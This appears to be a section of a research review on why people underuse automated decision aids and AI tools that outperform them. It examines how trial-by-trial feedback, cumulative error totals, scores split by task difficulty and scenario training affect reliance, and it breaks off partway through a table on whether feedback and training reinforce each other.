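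A rule that is right 70% of the time is wrong on three cases in ten, and someone who gets feedback on every case will see all of those errors and be tempted to look for a better rule. Arkes and colleagues suggested that people switch to a new hypothesis after an incorrect trial. When the grades only make the outcome more or less likely, an error does not mean that the strategy was bad, so people can abandon the best one available without knowing it. A participant who goes against the rule on 30% of cases, chosen without regard to where it fails, will be right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases instead of 70%.

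An operator should give other people's results more weight when people differ little in accuracy and when the operator's own record is short. The updating formula from the previous section can combine other people's results with the operator's own. Suppose that people average 60% on a task, and that their true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of about 8 points. The average then counts as much as about 40 of the operator's own trials. If an operator gets 15 of their first 20 cases right, their observed accuracy is 75%, but the best estimate of their true accuracy is (24 + 15) / (40 + 20), or 65%. They should still follow a rule that is 70% accurate. If they keep up the same rate for 200 trials, the estimate rises to 72.5% and they are justified in relying on their own judgement.

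Other people's results are therefore most useful at the start, when an operator may conclude from a lucky run that they are better than the aid. The warning about "most people" came at the right time, but it left out the two figures participants needed for this calculation, the average and the spread.

### Why feedback about the self can backfire

Comparing someone with other people may also change what they are trying to do. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), a meta-analysis by Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi, proposes that feedback works by directing attention to one of three levels. From lowest to highest, these are the details of the task and how to do it, the motivation to do it, and wider concerns, including people's view of themselves. The analysis suggests that feedback becomes less effective as attention moves from the task towards the self.

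For example, a soldier-detection trainee might hear that they tend to miss soldiers in shadow, that they have made 40 errors and should aim for 30, or that they did worse than most trainees. The last remark doesn't help with the next slide, and may leave the trainee thinking about what kind of observer they are. If they respond by trying to prove themselves, they may rely on the aid even less. The Army group's John Henry effect, in which operators seemed to compete with a machine, would be an example. Arkes and colleagues also found that people used the rule less when researchers gave them more motivation to do well.

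But the theory concerns how well people perform a task, which is a different outcome from whether they use an aid. Discouraging feedback could make people give up on their own judgement and accept the machine's. That would count as a failure of motivation in most studies, but as an improvement here if the machine is better. Sieck and Arkes's successful exercise also consisted entirely of feedback about the participant. A defender of the theory could reply that the exercise kept attention on the task by asking for a numerical correction to a confidence rating, but this shows how hard it is to classify feedback before seeing whether it works.

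### Both records together

If operators compare two estimates, feedback on both should do more than feedback on either alone. *Does Feedback Increase Decision Aid Use Among Hiring Professionals?* (Thiele, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) tested this prediction with 900 people with at least two years of hiring experience. Each participant considered 20 pairs of fictional candidates, with scores for cognitive ability, conscientiousness and an unstructured interview. For each pair, they predicted both candidates' performance on a scale from 0% to 100% and chose one to hire.

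The aid was a formula that gave the three scores weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The researchers had already multiplied the scores by the weights, so participants could get the formula's prediction by adding three numbers. After each decision, some participants learned how far their own predictions had been from the candidates' actual performance, some learned how far off the formula had been, and others learned both or neither.

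Feedback on oneself, on the formula or on both did not change how often people's hiring choices matched the formula's, and there was no sign that it backfired. With about 18,000 choices, the data rule out a change of much more than a tenth in the odds of agreeing with the formula. People's numerical predictions moved slightly away from the formula's over the 20 decisions unless they received feedback on their own accuracy, but Thiele and colleagues describe this effect as close to zero.

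This null result is much firmer than one from two groups of ten, but several features of the experiment made an effect unlikely. Thiele and colleagues told everyone beforehand which scores were good predictors and which were weak, so participants could often agree with the formula without consulting it, and the measure counted any such agreement as use of the aid. Participants' initial trust in the formula had almost no correlation (0.001) with how often they later agreed with it, so the measure may not have captured reliance well.

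The formula's errors were also easy to see. The researchers generated each candidate's actual performance from the same weights plus a random component. On the natural reading of their equation, a typical random draw would turn a predicted 60% into an actual 80% or 36%. No method could have predicted the random component, so the formula was as good as any forecast could be, but participants regularly saw it miss by 20 points or more. In the sample feedback screen, the formula is off by 6.9 points for one candidate and the participant by 6, while for the other candidate the formula is off by 22.1 points and the participant by 47.

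Participants would have had to average 40 of their own errors and 40 of the formula's in their heads to learn from such screens which forecaster was better. Thiele and colleagues expected the two figures together to leave little doubt, but they showed them one decision at a time and never gave a total. The Army group, by contrast, gave some participants in its soldier-detection experiments both error counts for all 200 slides.

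## Feedback after every trial, as a total, or both

The students who received both totals had the figures they needed to choose well, but most still chose their own answers. In 2001, Dzindolet and colleagues reported that 81% of students did this after learning that the detector was far better than they were. The figure comes from a 1999 manuscript that appears to be an early version of the group's 2002 paper, *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids*.

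Two other experiments had similar results. In a 1999 poster by Moes, Knox, Pierce and Beck, *Should I decide or let the machine decide for me?*, students learned after 200 trials that the aid had made half as many errors as they had, and 67% still ignored its decisions. Beck and colleagues found in 2000 that 83% of operators relied on themselves despite feedback showing that the machine was better. The gap between 67% and 83% may be due to chance, which would often produce a difference that large with about 30 people in each group.

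These percentages show how much disuse remained after feedback. To work out how much the feedback removed, we also need to know how many similar people rely on themselves without feedback. If 95% would do so, and seeing a total lowers the share to 81%, the total has helped 14 in every 100 people.

The students' written explanations suggest why the totals did not persuade more of them. In one of the experiments, 23% justified their disuse by saying that they trusted the aid less than themselves. Better evidence might change their minds, but it is less likely to persuade those who felt a duty to rely on themselves or wanted to stay in control. However, people do not always know why they chose as they did, and some may have given whichever reason sounded best.

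### The expectation of a perfect machine

The forecasts mentioned earlier, of about 14 errors in 200 trials for a machine (about 93% correct) and 46 for a human helper (about 77% correct), come from one of the 2002 experiments. Half of the participants expected to see the contrast detector's answer before judging each slide, and the other half expected to see the previous participant's.

Participants were more likely to disuse automated aids than human ones, even though people with these expectations ought to rely more on the machine. A sense of duty cannot explain the difference, because participants mentioned duty more often when the alternative was another person's answers.

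Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that people have a "perfect automation" schema, a general expectation that machines hardly ever fail. A machine's error contradicts this expectation, so operators notice and remember it. They expect human errors, so they soon forget them.

If the detector and the previous participant each made 20 errors, the detector would have made about 6 more than people forecast, which is disappointing, and the participant about 26 fewer, which is impressive. An ideal learner would still rate the two almost equally. If the learner gave each forecast the weight of ten trials, the updating formula would put the detector's accuracy at 90% and the participant's at 89%. The explanation therefore works only if operators give a machine's errors more weight than they deserve.

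Operators who underestimate their own errors need to exaggerate the detector's less before the two seem equally accurate. If the detector made 20 errors, an operator who knows that they made 40 would have to count each of the detector's errors as two. An operator who believes that they made only 25 would have to count each as 1.25. Among operators who have no totals, modestly exaggerating the detector's errors while underestimating their own could therefore produce a lot of disuse. Operators who have the totals need not rely on memory, so the schema can explain their choice only if they disregard or doubt the figures.

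Later research has divided the schema into two parts. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a questionnaire that measures high expectations of automation separately from the all-or-none belief that automation either works perfectly or does not work at all. The two were only weakly correlated, and only all-or-none belief significantly predicted a loss of trust after errors. This weakens the link between the forecasts and the disuse, because someone who forecasts 14 errors has high expectations but already accepts that the machine will sometimes fail. Dzindolet and colleagues may be right that some operators give up on a machine after a few errors, but the forecasts are not good evidence of it.

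### What operators see on each trial

A total reports only how many errors the detector made, whereas an operator who sees its answers slide by slide also forms an impression of individual errors. Suppose again that the operator makes 40 errors in 200 slides and the detector 20, and that their errors are independent. On average, the slides divide as follows:

| | Detector right | Detector wrong |
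|---|---|---|
| **Operator right** | 144 | 16 |
| **Operator wrong** | 36 | 4 |

The operator and the detector disagree on 52 slides. If the operator trusts their own judgement and never learns the correct answers, they will count all 52 as detector errors and conclude that the detector is right only 74% of the time. Trial-by-trial feedback corrects this by showing that the detector was right in 36 of the 52 disagreements.

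But it also draws attention to the 16 slides on which the detector failed and the operator succeeded. The operator may conclude from these that they should decide for themselves. That would be reasonable if they could choose slide by slide and recognise such slides in advance. In the aid-after version, they make one choice for the whole batch, so the 36 slides should outweigh the 16. Seeing the detector's individual errors can therefore undo the effect of a total that favours it, even if the operator estimates both error rates correctly.

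Operators may also give too much weight to a recent error. However, in the earlier example of a learner with a slow and a fast rate, the operator's estimate recovered after one correct answer. Only an error on the last slide would then distort the choice. A detector that is right 90% of the time makes an error there in one case out of ten, so recency alone could not produce disuse rates of 67% or more.

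In three studies from 2003, Dzindolet and colleagues examined the effect of seeing an automated aid make errors. Participants at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had been told why the aid might err (third study). In the second study, participants relied on the aid appropriately only when they both received continuous feedback on its superiority and could not see its individual mistakes.

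Trial-by-trial feedback normally gives operators a growing record and also shows them every failure. The second study suggests that the record helps but seeing each failure hurts. A designer could offer mostly the record by updating both error counts every 20 slides or so, since an update after every slide would reveal each error as it happened. Outside the laboratory, however, operators who cannot see where an aid fails cannot learn to overrule it there, and if the aid is less accurate than the operator, hiding its mistakes could encourage misuse.

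Research on algorithms has found the same reaction to visible errors, known as algorithm aversion. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) cites a finding that people avoid an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make an error, even when they notice that it outperforms the human forecaster. If people have noticed which forecaster is better, their avoidance is closer to an intent error than to an appraisal error, and more evidence of the algorithm's superiority may not help. But they may have noticed the algorithm's past success without expecting it to continue.

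How a record is presented can matter too. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes a study in which participants saw an adviser's past performance as a series of numbers instead of one average. This reduced algorithm appreciation, the tendency to give advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm than from a person. The series gave participants more information than the average, which they could have worked out from it. Whether favouring the algorithm less improved their decisions depends on how good the algorithm was.

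Summary figures don't reliably increase reliance either. Participants in the aid-first experiment learned near the start how reliable their detector was, but this didn't change how much they relied on it. Dzindolet and colleagues suggested that feedback after every trial might have worked better. But they also cite a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller in which publicising an alarm's trustworthiness reduced the "cry wolf" effect, where people ignore an alarm that has given false warnings. An overall figure may be more persuasive when people have no confident judgement of their own.

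### Failures at tasks people find easy

Operators can recognise some of an aid's errors without feedback. If a soldier is standing in plain view and the detector's answer is "absent", the operator knows it is wrong. On a hard slide, the operator would need to see the correct answer to recognise an error. Without feedback, operators therefore mostly notice errors they would not have made themselves, which makes the aid look worse compared with them than it is.

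Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested the effect of such errors in *Automation failures on tasks easily performed by operators undermine trust in automated aids* (2006). Participants searched for targets with an aid that missed some targets on either easy or difficult trials. Those who had seen it fail on easy trials trusted it less, and disagreed with it more often on the difficult trials, where they most needed help. Expecting a helper that fails on easy trials to fail on hard ones makes sense when the helper is a person, since someone who cannot do the easy cases can rarely do the hard ones, but it is less safe with a machine, because different cases may be hard for it.

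Modern AI has made this mismatch more common. AI systems can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard, a pattern researchers call the "jagged frontier". In two studies, one by Papenmeier and colleagues and one by Raux and Dreyfuss, people judged a system or performer less accurate if its errors came on tasks labelled "easy". *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites both studies and tests whether such errors also make people less willing to use an AI tool.

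In this study, 577 US adults each saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. One, three or five of the attempts failed. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Participants predicted the outcome of each attempt, earning 10 cents for a correct prediction, and then saw the actual outcome. After the ten attempts they saw a summary that included the percentage of errors, so they received both trial-by-trial and cumulative feedback.

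In the second phase, participants bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the prompts themselves. They earned 50 cents for each successful diagram. The computer drew a random price for each task, and participants paid that price and used the tool if their bid was at least as high. Under this procedure, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth.

The average bid was 27 cents after one error in ten attempts, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People who took the observed success rate as their own chance of success, and cared only about average earnings, would have paid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids fell by only 6 cents, while these values fell by 20. Part of the difference is reasonable, since ten attempts are a short record and success also depended on the participant's prompt. Still, by this standard, participants bid close to the right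 amount after five errors but far too little after one.

Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than errors on hard ones, contrary to the researchers' expectation. Bids averaged 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference of about one cent before rounding. The standard error was also about one cent, so a large difference is unlikely, but easy errors could still reduce bids by about 3 cents more than hard ones, which would matter because it is as large as the effect of two additional errors.

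Easy errors did more harm to participants' general opinion of how useful AI is to them, but the difference was significant only on a one-tailed test and was not the main outcome. If the difference is real, people may consider AI less useful after it fails at something simple but still pay as much for its help.

The result is compatible with the 2006 experiments because the choices were different. Participants in the diagram study could use the tool or give up the chance of a reward, but could not draw the diagram themselves, so they had no reason to compare the tool's failures with their own ability. An operator who sees a detector miss an obvious soldier, by contrast, can think, "I would have got that one". The summary of errors may also have limited the effect of the easy failures by reminding participants how often the tool had succeeded. Anthis and colleagues did not test this, but a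 further experiment could, by leaving out the summary for half of the participants.

### Several forms of feedback together

Beck and colleagues found that most operators ignored favourable feedback about a machine. They then reported that disuse fell when operators received several forms of feedback on both their own performance and the machine's. Later discussions of performance feedback rely on this result, but it appears to be available only in brief summaries.

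In their 2001 report, Dzindolet and colleagues state that disuse fell when participants learned, "after each trial and/or at the end", that the detector was doing better than they were. They cite a paper by Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce, *Encouraging human operators to appropriately rely on automated decision aids*, from the proceedings of a military research symposium in 2000. They also state that "multiple forms of feedback" reduced disuse, citing a paper then awaiting publication.

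The second credit is probably a mistake. According to the report's reference list, the unpublished paper was about the aid-first experiment, and the report suggests that future research might add trial-by-trial feedback to that experiment. The symposium paper, which used the aid-after version, is a much more likely source.

Neither summary gives the number of participants or the rate of disuse. The phrase "and/or" could mean that each form of feedback helped and both together helped more, or that all three arrangements worked about equally well. The summaries are good evidence that the group saw feedback reduce disuse, but weak evidence that combining the two forms works better than using the better one alone.

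The group's results can be set side by side:

| What participants learned | When | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's reliability, as a percentage | Near the start | Relied on it equally at 60%, 75% and 90% |
| That the aid had made half as many errors as they had | After 200 trials | 67% relied on themselves |
| Both error totals, with the detector far ahead | After 200 trials | 81% relied on themselves |
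| That the detector was doing better | After each trial, at the end, or both | Disuse fell, by an unstated amount |
| That the aid was doing better, with its individual mistakes hidden | Continuously | Relied on it appropriately |

The fall in disuse with trial-by-trial feedback and the 2003 finding that such feedback worked only when the mistakes were hidden can both be true. Feedback might lower disuse from 90% to 60%, for example, and still leave most people making the wrong choice. The studies also differed in what participants saw and how the researchers judged reliance, so the rows do not form a ranking.

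### Comparison, repetition or more information

If several forms of feedback work better than one, this may be because they supply both sides of the comparison, repeat the message, or contain more information.

Showing people both their own results and the automation's cannot be the whole explanation, because the students already had both totals when 81% of them chose to rely on themselves. The experiment with hiring professionals also found no benefit from showing people their own errors alongside the formula's, although it showed them after each decision rather than as totals. Both totals may still be necessary, since operators who see only the detector's have to guess their own.

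More information is an unlikely explanation in the aid-after version, because the two totals already show which set of answers has the higher expected payment. A list of who was right on each slide adds nothing to the choice. The study that replaced an average with a series of numbers suggests that more detail can even make people less willing to rely on an algorithm. But slide-by-slide results might make the totals easier to believe, because a student who has seen their own errors as they happened has less reason to suspect that the experimenter invented the final figures.

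Repeated feedback fits what is known about how people update their beliefs better than a single total does. In the three-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues, about two-thirds of the reported beliefs did not change from one trial to the next. Feedback on every slide gives operators 200 chances to revise their view, while a single total gives them one. More chances would not help people who never change their estimates. Repetition may also work for a less welcome reason, which is that students who keep hearing that the machine is better may take it as a hint about what the experimenter wants them to choose.

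Timing complicates all three explanations. Trial-by-trial feedback starts before operators have settled on a view of their own performance, whereas a final total comes after they have relied on themselves for 200 trials. In the experiments by Sieck and Arkes, the one exercise that clearly increased use of the equation also came before participants had encountered the aid. A total given early might therefore work as well as a total combined with trial-by-trial feedback.

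The obvious experiment would compare four groups, given no feedback, feedback after every trial, a final total, or both. Suppose that without feedback 80% of participants rely on themselves rather than the automation, compared with 70% with either form alone and 40% with both. Combining the two forms would then reduce disuse by 40 points, 20 more than the sum of their separate effects. The experiment would need about 160 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting those extra 20 points, or 640 in all, more than twice as many as took part in the three 2002 experiments.

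Even that experiment would show only whether the combination works better, not why. To find out whether comparison matters, researchers could give three groups the same number of messages. People in one group would see their own total twice, those in another would see the detector's total twice, and those in the third would see each total once. Researchers could test the effect of repetition by showing the same two totals either once or on several screens. Showing running totals after 50, 100, 150 and 200 slides would not isolate that effect, because the timing of the feedback would change too. To test the effect of detail, they could present the same record at the end either as two totals or as a list of results for each slide.

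A good design also needs an aid that is worse than the operator. Feedback that improves appraisal should move people towards a better aid and away from a worse one, whereas feedback that only makes the aid more prominent might increase reliance on both. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* illustrates part of such a design. Participants judged from the length of vertical bars whether a product was faulty, with help from an alarm system that was more sensitive for some and less sensitive for others. Half of each group received feedback after every decision. However, everyone had received feedback during training, so even those who got none afterwards had some idea of how well they and the alarm performed. An experiment to measure the full effect of feedback would have to withhold it during training as well.

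Finally, researchers could ask participants for both error counts just before they choose. A combination that works by correcting appraisal errors should make these answers more accurate. Participants who give the right counts and still choose the worse option have not misjudged who did better, and showing them the same figures again is unlikely to change their choice. The training that Beck and colleagues added to feedback in 2007 was meant for operators like these.

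## Feedback broken down by task difficulty

The soldier-detection slides ranged from easy to hard, but the error totals the Army group showed participants combined them all. If the aid is better on some items and the operator on others, even an accurate total can lead to a poor choice. The operator would do best with selective reliance, using the aid only on the kinds of item where it is more accurate.

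Liang and colleagues built a task of this kind, with an algorithm that was right 70% of the time on both easy and hard items. A typical participant working alone was right on about 95% of easy items but only 52% of hard ones, barely better than guessing between two answers.

| Policy | Easy items | Hard items | Overall, with equal numbers of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rely on oneself | 95% | 52% | 73.5% |
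| Always rely on the algorithm | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Oneself on easy items, the algorithm on hard ones | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |

An operator who sees only the overall scores, 73.5% for themselves and 70% for the algorithm, will rely on themselves throughout. They make no appraisal error about the task as a whole, because they rank the two correctly, but they lose 9 points through disuse of the algorithm on the hard items. If more than 58% of the items were hard, the algorithm would have the higher overall score, and an operator who followed it throughout would lose points on the easy items instead. The loss is greatest, at over 10 points, when the overall scores are equal and the choice seems not to matter.

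Splitting a record by difficulty leaves fewer trials for each figure, but it still helps here because the operator and the algorithm differ much more within each category than overall. After 80 items, half of them hard, the overall difference of 3.5 points is only about half a standard error, so the algorithm would come out ahead by chance about three times in ten. The 18-point difference on the 40 hard items is 1.7 standard errors, and the 25-point difference on the 40 easy ones is 3.1. If the operator and the algorithm differed by the same amount on every kind of item, splitting the record would only add noise.

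### Selective reliance before any scores

In the first two experiments by Liang and colleagues, the algorithm's recommendations appeared automatically. In one, 55 psychology students judged whether mammograms showed cancer. In the other, 32 students watched displays of 300 moving dots, some of which moved together, and judged whether that group was going left or right. The group made up 20% or 25% of the dots on easy displays and 1% or 2% on hard ones.

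Everyone practised on easy items and saw the correct answer after each one, then took a test without feedback. In alternate blocks of the test, the algorithm gave a recommendation on half the items. The researchers told students it would be right 70% of the time.

On easy items, students were right 89% of the time with mammograms and 92% with dots. The recommendations made little difference, so students must have overruled most of the wrong ones. On hard items, the recommendations raised accuracy by 13 points for mammograms and 4 points for dots. Students still reached only 59% and 60%, but would have reached 70% by following every recommendation.

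The algorithm may have contributed little to the gain on mammograms. It only ever recommended "cancer", and 70% of the images it marked did show cancer, compared with half of the images in the blocks without it. *Adapting to the algorithm* reports in its supplement that most students answered "cancer" more than 70% of the time, whether or not they had a recommendation. A student who could not tell the images apart, ignored the algorithm and answered "cancer" 75% of the time would score 50% in the blocks without it and 60% on the images it marked. The dot task gives clearer evidence, because students did not favour one answer there. They answered "left" on 46% of hard items without the algorithm and on 61% when it recommended "left".

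These students relied on the algorithm selectively even though they had never received a score on hard items. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* also found, in three experiments, that people relied more on an algorithm's advice as questions became harder. People can often feel that an item is hard, but they may not know how badly they do on such items. They could learn this from a separate score.

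### Separate scores for easy and hard items

In the second experiment, 162 students judged dots and could ask for the algorithm's recommendation by pressing a key and waiting one second. Half of them trained on easy items only, and the other half also trained on a block of hard items. After each of the six test blocks, half of each group received feedback showing their percentages correct on easy and hard items, the number of times they had asked for the algorithm's recommendation, and a table of their earlier scores. The feedback did not include the algorithm's scores, but all students had been told in the instructions that it was 70% accurate on both kinds of item.

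Students asked for help on about 8% of easy items. Those who had trained on hard items asked for help on 40% of them, and the others on 30%. The extra practice did not make students better at hard items, so it probably increased requests by showing them how badly they did. When students asked about a hard item, they usually accepted the answer. Their scores fell short of the ideal mainly because they asked too rarely.

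Block feedback had no effect on requests overall, but its effect seemed to depend on training. These are the average rates across easy and hard items:

| Training | Requests with block feedback | Requests without it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy and hard items | 27% | 21% |
| Easy items only | 15% | 24% |

The fall among students who had trained only on easy items was statistically significant, but the increase among those who had trained on hard items was not. The fall was in the wrong direction, because the algorithm was better than almost everyone at hard items.

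Liang and colleagues suggest that students used the scores to track their own improvement instead of comparing themselves with the algorithm. Someone who hopes to get better at a task may see asking for help as a lost chance to practise. Some students also said they wanted to compete with the algorithm, much like the operators in the Army group's study of the John Henry effect. Students also had little financial incentive to ask for help. At about one Australian cent per correct answer, a typical student who asked about all 240 hard items would have earned roughly 45 cents extra for four minutes of waiting.

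The way the researchers calculated the scores may have encouraged this. The screens gave one score for all hard items, including those on which the student had asked for help. A student who gets 52% of hard items right alone, and follows the algorithm on 40% of them, will score about 59%. That looks like a 7-point improvement since training, although the whole gain came from the algorithm.

Another possibility is that feedback corrected students' underestimates of their own performance. After training, but before seeing their scores, students predicted how they would do on another 100 items of the same difficulty. In Liang and colleagues' experiments that included training on hard items, 102 of 147 students predicted a lower score on such items than they had just achieved. Students who had trained only on easy items may have been just as pessimistic when they first met hard ones, until the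 block feedback showed them that they were getting more than half right. That would have given them some reason to feel more confident, but still not enough to do without the algorithm.

These explanations predict different results. If students ask less because they are tracking their progress, they should ask more when researchers remove the table of earlier scores and show only the latest block. If feedback works by correcting an underestimate, removing the table should matter less, and requests should fall most among students whose predictions were too low. Researchers could test the effect of the mixed scores by reporting accuracy with and without help separately. They could also announce the last block in advance, since students who were avoiding the algorithm in order to practise would then have less reason to avoid it. However, Liang and colleagues had not predicted the interaction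 between training and feedback, so researchers should first test whether it replicates.

### Adding the algorithm's scores and a hint

In the third experiment, Liang and colleagues tried to direct students' attention to how their scores compared with the algorithm's. All 65 students trained on easy and hard items and saw the algorithm's scores beside their own after each block. The researchers also gave 33 of them a hint that using the algorithm selectively for hard items could bring their score on those items to 70%. After each block, these students also saw how much better or worse they would have done on the hard items by following that strategy.

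| | With hint | Without hint |
|---|---|---|
| Requests on hard items | 56% | 47% |
| Requests on easy items | 17% | 11% |
| Correct on hard items | 65% | 63% |
| Correct on easy items | 92% | 95% |

The hint made no significant difference to requests or accuracy. Students who received it asked more often about both kinds of item, and their two scores averaged 78.5%, against 79% for the others. But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect on requests. If the hint really raised them by the observed average of 7.5 points, the experiment would have needed about 290 students for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

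The payment scheme also gave students a reason to stop asking for the algorithm's help. They earned a $2 bonus for averaging at least 80% on easy items, and another $3 if they also scored above 65% on hard items in two of the six blocks. A student who always used the algorithm on hard items would pass the 65% mark in about four blocks, but requests on hard items earned no further bonus after the first two successes. In each group, 25 students reached the target. Those with the hint passed the mark in more blocks on average, 4.2 against 3.3. However, the test of this difference appears to cover only the 50 students who reached the target, and Liang and colleagues treat it cautiously.

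Requests on hard items were more common in this experiment than in the previous one, even without the hint. The algorithm's scores may explain the increase, but the researchers had also changed the payments and added a page explaining why the algorithm's accuracy would vary between blocks. They never compared students who saw the algorithm's scores with students who did not in the same experiment. They also did not compare separate scores for easy and hard items with a single overall score, although the worked example suggests that separating the scores should help. A direct test would need four groups, with either one overall score or two separate ones, and with or without the algorithm's results.

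The experiments suggest that an accurate description of an aid can keep people relying on it after it makes obvious mistakes. On easy items, students could usually see for themselves whether the algorithm was right. In the last two experiments, 73 students asked it about at least one easy item during the first 20 trials, and those who saw it make more mistakes did not clearly avoid it on hard items later. In the experiments by Madhavan and colleagues, by contrast, the effect of failures on easy trials carried over to hard ones. Liang and colleagues think the 70% figure prepared their students for mistakes. The evidence from their experiments is fairly weak, because only about ten easy items came up in the first 20 trials, so students had few chances to see the algorithm fail.

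### Breaking down only the machine's record

A designer may be able to break down the machine's record but have no record for the operator. *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) tested this situation with 240 people. Participants saw the age, education, occupation and working hours of twelve individuals. For each individual, they either predicted whether the person earned over $50,000 a year or delegated the prediction to an AI. One group could look up how the AI's accuracy varied with these attributes, another could look up how income varied with them, and a third could look up both.

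Seeing the AI's accuracy figures improved the joint result by 2.5 points compared with seeing neither kind of information, and seeing the income figures improved it by 1.7, but neither gain was significant. Seeing both improved it by 7.2 points, which was significant. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that people need to judge both their own abilities and the AI's, and that each kind of information helps with only one of these judgements. That would fit the idea of perceived utility, but people also learned how to do the task from the income figures, and nobody saw a record of their own accuracy. The combined gain is 3 points more than the sum of the separate gains, but with about 60 people per group and twelve cases each, that difference could easily be due to chance.

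Extra detail can also make people rely on an aid more without making them more selective about when to rely on it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) examined advice, not performance feedback, from an AI that was right on 75% of trials. When the researchers broke the advice down by type of input and added explanations, people followed correct advice more often (77.4% of the time instead of 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% instead of 43.8%). They made more correct decisions overall only because the AI was usually right.

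### Recognising which items are which

Separate scores are useful only if operators can tell which score applies to the item in front of them. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) made this easy by marking mathematics problems in blue or green. People had solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI had solved 66% of each. Always choosing the AI would give 66% correct answers and always choosing a human 50.5%, but choosing humans for blue problems and the AI for green ones would give 72%.

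Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to the AI or a randomly chosen human, and learned after each whether their choice had succeeded. They then made a final choice for each colour. When the researchers presented the AI as an impersonal "black box", 73% of participants chose the best split and 15% chose the AI for everything. When they gave it a name and a humanlike manner, the figures were 55% and 34%. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that presenting the AI as humanlike leads people to assume it finds the same problems hard as humans do. Someone who assumes this and sees the AI beat humans on hard problems will expect it to beat them on easy ones too.

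Most participants nevertheless learned to be selective, perhaps because the alternative to the AI was another person's answer, so they had no skill of their own to practise or defend. The difficulty labels probably helped as well. An earlier sample of 309 people did the same task without being told that the blue problems were at grade-school level and the green ones at high-school level. In that sample, the black-box presentation again made people less likely to choose the AI for everything, but not more likely to choose the best split. Dreyfuss and Raux think many had misjudged which colour was harder for humans. Neither sample included a group without feedback, so the study cannot show how much of the learning was due to feedback.

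Outside the laboratory, items are seldom labelled by difficulty, so operators have to judge it themselves. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) found that people delegated poorly to an AI because they could not assess their own abilities correctly. The published version, *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, reports that joint performance improved when the AI delegated items to the human, but not when the human delegated items to the AI.

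## Adding training in how to act on the figures

Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce tested scenario training in *Automation Usage Decisions* (2007). This training shows operators how an optimal decision maker chooses once the operator's and the machine's error rates are known. Participants completed 200 training trials and then made a single choice between relying on themselves and relying on a machine. Some received performance feedback, and some also received scenario training. When the machine was the better option, 84% of those who had received neither chose to rely on themselves, compared with 55% of those who had received feedback alone and 29% of those who had received both.

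The 84% can serve as a rough baseline for the group's earlier experiments, where 67% to 83% of participants relied on themselves after learning that the machine was better. If about 84% would have done so without feedback, then feedback made almost no difference in some of those experiments, whereas in 2007 it reduced disuse by 29 percentage points. Chance could account for part of the contrast, but with 30 people per group it would seldom produce a gap as wide as the one between 81% and 55%. The feedback or the participants therefore probably differed in some way that affected the results.

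### What scenario training teaches

Each scenario gives the error rates of a person and a machine. The operator works out the expected yield of relying on each, and sees that an optimal decision maker chooses the higher. For example, a scenario might describe someone who made 30 errors in 100 judgements, with a machine that made 15, and offer a dollar for each correct answer on ten further judgements. The person can expect to earn $7.00 from their own answers and $8.50 from the machine's, so they should choose the machine. If the error counts were reversed, they should choose their own answers. The expected earnings don't depend on how hard the person worked or whether they feel they ought to earn the money through their own effort.

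An exercise like this is meant to correct intent errors, in which the operator knows which option is better and chooses the other. It cannot correct appraisal errors directly, because it contains no information about how many errors the trainee or the machine they are using has made. Feedback is meant to correct appraisal errors by supplying those counts, but it gives no rule for using them.

Each treatment probably also reduces some of the errors the other is meant to reduce. People who have practised comparing error rates may pay more attention to the real ones when they see them, which would improve their appraisal. Feedback showing a very large gap in error rates may also make people less willing to act against it. A fall in disuse after scenario training therefore does not prove that the training reduced intent errors.

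Scenario training might also work simply by revealing what the experimenter wants. Participants who have just seen several examples in which the sensible person picks the machine may pick it to be agreeable. As with feedback, researchers could test this with an inferior machine. If participants learned only that the researchers favour machines, the training should increase misuse.

General training and experience may not help people accept good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with members of the public. The cadets were less likely to accept incorrect advice from an automated system. But the two groups rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate (45.1% and 44.4%), although the researchers had expected a difference. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, so the comparison cannot show what their training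 did. Rejecting correct advice is also not always disuse, because a person may have had good reason to doubt it at the time. Still, whatever made the cadets more careful did not make them more willing to follow good advice, which scenario training is supposed to do.

Telling people the right strategy may not be enough either. Liang and colleagues gave participants a hint about when to use an algorithm, but it made no significant difference. The hint was specific to that algorithm, whereas scenario training teaches people how to choose for any pair of error rates. That could explain the different results, but so could the small size of Liang's experiment.

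### Whether feedback and training reinforce each other

Feedback combined with training reduced disuse more than feedback alone. Training might have reduced disuse by the same amount without feedback, so we cannot conclude that the two reinforce each other. To test that, we need to compare their combined effect with the sum of their separate effects.

Feedback alone removed 84 − 55 = 29 points of disuse. If training alone left disuse at *T*%, it removed 84 − *T* points. Adding the two reductions together predicts that the rate for people who received both would be

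84 − 29 − (84 − *T*) = *T* − 29

The actual rate was 29%. The combination therefore beats simple addition, which predicts *T* − 29, only if *T* is above 58, meaning that training alone left more than 58% of participants relying on themselves.

Different ideas about how the treatments work imply different values of *T*:

| Assumption | Disuse after training alone | Rate that addition predicts for both | Actual rate for both |
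|---|---|---|---|
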